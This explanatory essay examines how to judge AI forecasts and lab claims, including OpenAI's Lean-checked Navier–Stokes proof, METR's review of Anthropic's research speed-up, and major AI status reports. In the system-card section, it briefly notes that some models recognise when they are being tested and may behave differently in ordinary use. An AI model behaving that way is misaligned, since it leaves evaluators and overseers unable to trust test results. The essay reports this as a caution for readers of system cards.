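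Their record in the AI Digest survey is more independent evidence, although Lifland helped run the survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But, as expected, one overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and the other two overestimated it on RE-Bench.

A pace of 70% to 90% is impressive for such a specific scenario, and most other forecasters were further off. But that figure covers only the early part of the scenario, in which AI improved much as before. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will then greatly speed up its own development, and progress in 2025 barely tested that.

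### Were company leaders too optimistic?

Todd's rule of thumb is that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. By that standard, their predictions were too optimistic but still useful.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression. The website grades well-known public predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by 4 September 2026 had come true. That prediction concerned the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, on which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a bet. Three of the four failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The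 fourth was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

The two verdicts differ largely because they cover different predictions. Todd mostly used numerical forecasts, such as those of test scores and revenue, where many people had answered the same question. The Ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, and cautious forecasts rarely get much attention. Six of its 11 predictions were still open, and the settled ones tend to have short deadlines, so a wrong prediction of change within a year is counted as a failure sooner than a wrong prediction of change within ten. Only five predictions were settled, and if one more of the five had come true, the success rate would have doubled to 40%.

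The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "no", so anyone who had confidently said yes was wrong, but AI then reached 94% by September 2026. Someone could therefore use the same benchmark to show that bold forecasters expected progress too soon or that LEAP's median expert expected it much too late.

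Vague predictions leave even more room for judgement. The Ledger marks Altman's prediction about agents as a failure, while Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their own claim that AI would work more like an employee in 2025 as "fairly accurate". The Ledger judged Hinton's prediction by the number of radiologists, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is a good test of whether AI had replaced radiologists, but not of whether it was better at their work, which Hinton also predicted. The Ledger's tally of successes and failures also doesn't allow for probabilities, though a person can sensibly bet on an event they think unlikely if the odds are good enough.

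Whether forecasters look too cautious can depend on what is measured, even when many people answer precise questions. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications, according to an earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Todd's verdict is well supported for test scores and company revenue since early 2025, but it doesn't follow that people were too cautious about when AI would replace workers, which is closer to what the leaders in the Ledger predicted.

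### From next year's scores to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants in the 2022 tournament were on the 38 settled questions and how likely they thought disasters were by 2100. The tournament therefore gives little sign that accuracy over a year or two identifies the people to trust about later decades. This is a weak test, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and 38 may be too few to separate skill from luck. Still, neither optimists nor pessimists about the far future can claim the better record from that tournament.

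In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher AI test scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate. The group that expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Long-range forecasts may also follow habit instead of evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* asks whether experts have changed their minds or are continuing an old tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away. ESPAI's 2023 and 2024 rounds fit that pattern, with dates 24 and 18 years away, as does LEAP's forecast, at 24 years. ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds gave dates 45 and 37 years away, well outside that range. Future rounds will provide a better test, because habit becomes the more likely explanation if the expected date moves about a year later every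 year.

Some medium-range forecasts can be checked in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. One question won't settle which group forecasts better, but the institute will also be able to check whether people who did well over three years still do well over eight.

Short-term results can already weaken some arguments that AGI will arrive late. Anyone who expected it late because they thought AI would struggle with FrontierMath until 2030 no longer has that reason. But these results don't weaken the argument that high test scores won't translate into useful work, which is consistent with the small effects on employment so far.

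## Two laboratory claims and how outsiders can check them

Nobody can check a forecast before its date arrives, but AI companies also make claims about what their systems have already done. Two such claims from the autumn of 2026 differed greatly in how easily outsiders could check them. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem, and published the proof. Anthropic reported that AI was doing a growing share of the company's research, but most of the best evidence on how much this speeds up progress is confidential.

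### What OpenAI's model proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The main one is:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (high for honey, low for water) and **f** is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side lists what causes it.

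Viscosity tends to smooth out a flow, but nobody knew whether it always does so fast enough to prevent a singularity, in which the velocity becomes infinite after a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that a singularity can form. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals towards a point, speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equation become enormous but cancel out, so the outside force stays smooth and the total energy stays finite.

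The proof needs an outside force because its fluid starts at rest and would otherwise never move. Clay's rules let a solver prove either that a fluid with no outside force always moves smoothly (statements A and B) or that a singularity can form when a smooth force is allowed (C and D). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Proving them answers the official problem but doesn't settle whether a singularity can form without a force.

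Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls the equations "fatally flawed", which is too strong for everyday purposes because engineers can still use them to design aircraft. The equations treat a fluid as continuous instead of as separate molecules, so if they produce an infinite velocity, they no longer describe a real fluid.

The result also shows little about what customers can expect. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 AI agents, running on a model that the public can't use. The agents found the solution after 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time if all of them ran throughout.

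### What a proof in Lean guarantees

OpenAI published the proof as a 166-page paper and in Lean, a computer language for proofs. Each step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps, and a small program rejects any step that doesn't. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Anyone can run the checking program on their own computer, so OpenAI's use of its own model isn't a problem.

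The Next Web is nearly right that nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, but someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the same as Clay's statement C. Statement C is that, for some starting motion and some force, no acceptable smooth solution exists. If the Lean version defined "acceptable" so strictly that no flow could qualify, Lean would accept a proof that no acceptable solution exists, but we would learn nothing about fluids from it.

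Specialists also have to check that the proof contains no extra assumptions or unfinished steps, the latter of which Lean lets authors leave in as placeholders. Lean can list both automatically. A person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but they are much shorter than the whole proof.

### What mathematicians have said

By late September, mathematicians believed that the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from the proof was very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought that it could help the field after serious rewriting. Mathematicians had hoped that a solution would give them new tools for studying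 fluids, but a correct proof that they can't follow doesn't provide those tools.

Mathematicians had also been getting close to a solution. Martin Hairer, of the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Those working on it included Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Before the announcement, mathematicians exchanged rumours about where OpenAI's proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Lean can't help with this, since it checks whether the steps are valid, not where the ideas came from.

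On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group, which includes Hairer, to help review and share new results. The group has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues them.

Clay may never give an official verdict. It considers a solution only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

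In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Some results may matter far more than others, so the total is a poor measure of how much mathematics has advanced. Calculating the model's success rate would also require knowing how many problems it attempted.

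### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published several measures of how much its AI, Claude, contributes to building new models. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into its programs) in May 2026. In September, Anthropic added an index that rates, from 0 to 5, how far AI has taken over each kind of research work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task (level 4) when it can do most of the work from a brief instruction, under human supervision. Claude hadn't reached level 5 (full autonomy) in any area.

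On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*. Its staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 people.

| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| 8 times, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
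| 26%, August 2026 (under 1% in February) | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| About 12 times, October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | Their own estimate of how much more productive AI makes them |
| Less than 2 times, August 2026 | Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's progress |
| About 2 times, October 2026 | METR, from Anthropic's data | Pace of progress from all causes, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

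METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause this speed-up. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

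### How the figures fit together

Anthropic's figures for code and for tasks that Claude "leads" don't measure how fast its models are improving. Claude could write nearly all the code without speeding up research if the extra code were useless, or if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

A real speedup in one part of AI research produces a smaller speedup in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the research, and experiments also need computing power. Better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

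Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred a larger gain from the eightfold increase in merged code. All the economic models he tried implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can do. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may overstate the gain. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

The staff's own estimates are the least reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure of 12 was double what staff had estimated with an earlier model a few months before. In METR's spring survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR considers Anthropic's polls very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Such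 estimates are also doubtful because programmers in an earlier METR trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Anthropic's "less than 2" is an estimate of the speed-up from AI alone, while METR's "about 2" is an estimate of the total speed-up, so the two don't contradict each other. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI. This fits the usual assumption that the effects of separate causes multiply. If AI makes progress 1.74 times as fast and everything else makes it 1.15 times as fast, progress doubles, and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale. At the ends of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2 or 2.4.

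The estimates also refer to different months. Anthropic finished training two new internal models between August and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 was lower than METR's partly because it left out unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a September report on Claude Opus 5.5.

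The difference matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company now says, in its latest filing for a stock-market listing, that it has reached this threshold. Anthropic based that judgement partly on what it expects from its next models. METR's range is too wide to show whether AI's effect had passed a factor of two by October.

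### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The best public models don't clearly show a speed-up. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra as it had been rising since 2024. METR's estimate depends partly on Anthropic models that nobody outside the company can use, and it compares Anthropic's models only with the company's earlier ones. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

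The philosopher Toby Ord has another explanation, which 80,000 Hours considers the strongest objection. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR's finding about computing power doesn't rule out Ord's explanation, because a company can increase its computing power at a steady rate and still use an unusually large amount of it on one model.

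Benjamin Todd had considered a similar explanation earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought a larger model was a more plausible reason for Anthropic's sudden progress than AI making its researchers three times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, but that AI's share has grown since then.

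METR repeated its analysis with different benchmarks and statistical methods, and nearly always found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. But every version relied on tasks that a computer can easily mark, which METR acknowledges could exaggerate the improvement. METR also says the index could understate progress, because AI's mathematics scores haven't been rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

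### What the redactions mean

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

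Anthropic could remove information but couldn't change METR's conclusions. METR could say whether those conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it said some did. This is better than a company report with no outside review. However, METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

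The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Readers can see the range around METR's finding that test scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and they can compare that pace with the progress of public models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. The estimate that 80% of the speed-up is due to AI is much harder to check, because most of the reasoning behind it is secret. The public evidence includes interviews and the fact that progress sped up around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Something else that changed in late 2025 could also fit that timing.

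Readers can't tell from secrecy alone which way a finding is wrong. Anthropic's earlier claim that Mythos Preview had needed little help from AI also rested on interviews it couldn't publish in detail, and those interviews supported a less dramatic conclusion.

### Checks that don't need expert knowledge

Readers can start with who did the measuring. OpenAI's proof passed a check that outsiders can repeat, whereas Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. METR falls in between, because it reached its own conclusions but Anthropic's staff collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR had also shown that it would criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the same risk didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

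A claim is more convincing if someone set the measure before seeing the result. Clay published its problem 26 years before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI couldn't change the problem to suit its result. Anthropic designed its own automation index and could have defined "leads" differently. METR's comparison depends on treating October 2025 as the turning point. If METR chose that month because the scores rose faster afterwards, its estimate is probably somewhat too high.

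Readers can also ask how many outsiders saw the evidence. Anyone can download OpenAI's Lean proof, but only METR's team saw most of the evidence for its estimate. If the team made a mistake, it would be hard for anyone else to find.

Readers can also ask who gains if people believe the claim, though incentives can run in both directions. Fast progress may make Anthropic more attractive to investors before its stock-market debut, and it supports the company's argument that the industry needs to slow down. But admitting that AI had doubled its pace would commit Anthropic to expensive precautions, which gives it a reason to report a lower figure. METR also has an interest, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, partly to track whether AI is speeding up its own development.

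Agreement from people with a reason to object is strong evidence. Maynard criticised OpenAI's behaviour, but his complaint about the proof was that it was hard to learn from, not that it was wrong. On AI research, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a much smaller speed-up, said that METR's report showed he had been seriously wrong. Lifland and colleagues were also surprised, since even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. These changes of mind are informative, but most of these people hadn't seen the redacted evidence either, and Ord's objection remains.

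A disputed biological discovery shows why the exact wording of a claim matters. On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Claude only "helped". But if Claude relied on the group's findings, the case is much weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries by itself. To settle this, outsiders would need to know what information Claude had and which steps it added.

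### How much to trust insiders

People inside AI companies sometimes know about progress long before anyone else can test it. OpenAI described the system behind its proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had only begun releasing that month. Anthropic's staff had also used models better than any the public had seen. Zvi argues that METR's findings shouldn't have surprised people, because insiders had been warning about them for some time. Anthropic's August estimate was lower than METR's later figure, so companies don't always choose the most impressive number.

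But insiders have products and shares to sell, and company leaders' boldest predictions have often come true late or not at all. Insiders also choose which results to announce and which details to keep secret. Their statements are a good reason to look for evidence, and they deserve more weight when the company publishes something that could prove them wrong. McCandlish has promised a report in which Anthropic analyzes its own pace of progress. It would be most useful if it separated the effect of AI from other causes and gave outsiders enough data to test the 80% estimate.

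## Reports that summarise the state of AI

Few readers have time to check claims like these. Several organisations do some of this checking and publish summaries. Some write a long report about once a year, while others update a web page when an important model comes out.

### Reports written for governments

In 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. This led to the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It focuses on risks from the most capable systems, so it leaves out some subjects from the first edition, such as bias and copyright.

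The UK government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides some of its support staff. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments can influence the report through their nominees but can't veto a finding, and the report doesn't necessarily represent their views.

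The contributors don't have to agree with all of it either. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal" technology, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that it could wipe out humanity.

The report handles disagreement mainly through its wording. One table lists what "most experts agree" AI can and can't do. For example, AI can write code for narrow, well-defined tasks but can't carry out projects lasting several days by itself. The table doesn't give the share of experts who agree, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. According to the report, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and there is little consensus on which is most likely.

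A few forecasts make the disagreement clearer. In one pilot study, experts in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%.

The team published two shorter updates between the first and second editions. The first, on capabilities, came out on 15 October 2025 and is reproduced in *First key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In November, Bengio and 68 co-authors (2025) published the second, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* on safeguards and risk management. The report's leaders admitted in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report couldn't keep up.

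The United Nations now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. It published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, and Ressa said it included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

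The UN report covers more subjects than the Safety Report, including education, human rights and the environment. It is especially useful on how badly AI can work outside rich countries. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) gives an example from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

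### What the AI Index collects

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is more like a statistical yearbook. It came out in April and is the ninth edition since 2017. Its chapters cover research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, government policy and public opinion. Much of the data comes from outside Stanford, supplied by Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and three data companies, Lightcast, Quid and Zeki.

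Stanford HAI relies on donations, according to its *AI Index* page. A set of notes on the report, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), lists Google, OpenAI, Infosys, Quid, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation as supporting partners. Five of the 18 members of the Index's steering committee hold posts at companies, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. So some of the companies whose models the Index compares also help to fund or direct it. That doesn't prove that they influence the results, and outsiders can check for slanted figures because Stanford publishes the data behind its charts.

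The Index is a good source for how much companies invest, how many models each country produces and how fast data centres are growing. Its list of main findings needs more careful reading. One finding is that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. The top score in February 2026 was 80.9%, but a reader could easily take the finding to mean that AI now solves nearly every task on the benchmark. OpenAI had also stopped using the benchmark two months before the Index came out.

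Figures for the use of AI vary just as much. The Index puts adoption of generative AI in the United States at 28.3%, while Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. The two sources must differ in what they counted, whom they counted or when, so a reader needs to read the note under the chart before quoting either number.

### Sources updated during the year

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on the most capable AI models. It had tested more than 30 when it published its first public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of results. Until then, it had mostly shared results with government and AI companies (AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). It also publishes shorter posts on new results, such as its tests of GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start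 to finish.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the trends report is meant to cut through "hype and misinformation". The institute (AISI) is well placed to do this because companies let it test their models, but that access can depend on politics. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the US government had asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, and dropped the request in October.

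Epoch AI's data pages are the easiest place to compare models across many benchmarks. They also track computing power, data centres and company revenue. METR's tracker shows the time horizons of individual models, with the uncertainty around each estimate. Both organisations can add a result within weeks and correct old ones, as METR did in March 2026. Readers who quote these pages should note the date, because the same page may show a different number a month later.

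### How one statement aged

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the best AI systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. They reached 80% only on much simpler tasks that take about 25 minutes. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and the two-hour figure matches METR's original estimate for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

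The first half of the statement was out of date before the report appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. The second half was still true, because that model's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. By May 2026, METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

The 80% horizon had therefore grown more than sevenfold since GPT-5. Some of that growth probably came from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 56%. If they raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by the same proportion, the real growth was about fivefold. At the seven-month doubling time that the Safety Report uses, fivefold growth would have taken about 16 months, but it took nine.

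Not all of the report's other statements have held up. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute's FrontierMath forecast for 2030, which AI had already beaten by September 2026. It also says most experts agreed that AI couldn't solve mathematical problems that need new insight, a view that is hard to maintain after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But its warning that AI fails at some simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones was still true when several new models recommended walking, rather than driving, to the car wash.

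A reader can check any such statement the same way. The introduction usually gives the cut-off date, the reference shows which model the researchers tested, and a live tracker shows what newer models have done since. Statements about the best score or the longest task need this check most. Explanations of how models work, or why tests mislead, usually stay accurate for longer.

### How to read a system card

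A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It is usually much more informative than the announcement, which tends to show only the best results.

A reader can start by checking exactly what the company tested. Testers may switch off safeguards to learn what a model could do, so a worrying result doesn't always mean that customers can get the same behaviour. The reasoning setting, the harness and the number of attempts matter too, especially if a table compares the new model with a rival, whose score may come from its own developer's tests under different conditions.

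Who ran each test also matters. An outside group with several weeks and full access can find problems that a group with a few days would miss. If the card quotes outside testers, their own report may contain doubts that the company's summary leaves out.

Claims about danger need close reading. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that a model might help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't mean the tests showed that it could. A finding of "no evidence" is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. A model that gives no harmful answers in a hundred trials could still give 30,000 in a million similar requests. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

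Finally, a reader can compare the card with the company's previous one. If a benchmark has disappeared, it may have become saturated, or the new model may have done badly on it. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report capability results, but that their reporting on safety and fairness is patchy. Most don't say whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data.

### Following a claim back to its source

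News articles often change a claim slightly when they shorten it. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* states that the United States has about 75% of global AI computing capacity. Further down, it quotes the UN report, where the 75% refers only to the 500 largest known computing clusters. The US share of all AI computing capacity could be higher or lower.

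Articles can also make a prediction sound more certain. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the UN panel said that AI agents "will soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Infostart's Hungarian article *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026) says only that this could happen if task lengths keep doubling every four to seven months. Readers would need to check the original to see which version is closer to what the panel wrote.

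A news article can quote a report accurately and still give an outdated figure. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, in Kenya's The Standard, repeats the Safety Report's figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. That figure is based on evidence from 2025, and by July 2026 the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at more than a billion.

Some claims pass through several publications. Linford's newsletter cites Reuters for the US government's change of mind about AISI, and the Reuters story credits The Telegraph. A reader who saw all three might count them as independent confirmations, though the first two rely on The Telegraph's report.

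Social-media posts are even harder to judge, because a screenshot of a chart often leaves out the date, the settings and the margin of error. If neither the post nor the replies lead to an original source, the claim is only a reason to look for one. The most useful things to check in the original are its date, its exact wording and what the number measures.

### Comparing the sources

| Source and publisher | Authors | Funding | Frequency | Best for | Main weakness |
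|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (UK government) | Bengio and more than 30 writers | UK government commissioned it | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Weighing evidence on risks | Out of date on the best models |
| *Preliminary Report* (UN) | 40 independent experts | UN body | Yearly, plus briefs | Effects around the world | Includes only widely accepted findings |
| AI Index (Stanford HAI) | Stanford staff and a steering committee | Donors and partners, including AI companies | Yearly | Investment, adoption and policy | Relies on other organisations' data |
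| Trends report and posts (AISI) | AISI's researchers | UK government | Irregular | Security risks | Depends on access to models |
| Data pages (Epoch AI) | Epoch's researchers | Grants and paid projects, including FrontierMath for OpenAI | Continuous | Comparing models over time | Mostly tidy tasks |
| Time-horizon tracker (METR) | METR's researchers | Donations | When METR tests a model | Length of software tasks | Unreliable above 16 hours |
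| System card | The developer's staff | The developer | With a new model | Test conditions and safeguards | The developer chooses what to include |

The government reports can be criticised for being slow and cautious, because waiting for broad agreement can keep out a new finding until it no longer matters. Ressa replies that the UN panel chose caution deliberately, because governments need evidence they can rely on. This is a good reason for caution when assessing whether a risk is real, but a poor one when someone wants to know what the best model can do this month.

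The AI Index has a different problem because it depends partly on figures from AI companies. Companies made over 90% of the notable models released in 2025, and they hold much of the data about them. Stanford HAI, which publishes the Index, warns that companies are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm their claims. Leaving out company figures would make the Index much less complete, so it is more practical for readers to notice which figures come from companies and give those figures less weight.

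Small groups run the live trackers. Their staff often think AI will be extremely important, which may affect what they choose to measure. But they publish enough detail for others to test their methods. Outsiders who reanalysed METR's data found that the overall trend held up well. METR also published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and Epoch announced the errors in FrontierMath. Groups that only wanted to make AI look impressive would have had little reason to do either.

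These sources also overlap. Bengio leads the Safety Report and, with Ressa, the UN panel. Nestor Maslej, who led the 2025 AI Index, was a core writer of the Safety Report, so the two publications share many measurements. The Safety Report takes its benchmark chart from Epoch and its chart of task lengths from METR, and the AI Index also uses Epoch's data. If all of them report rapid progress, a reader may be seeing the same few measurements several times. The UK AI Security Institute's results are a more independent check because it uses its own tests. In May 2026, it reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.
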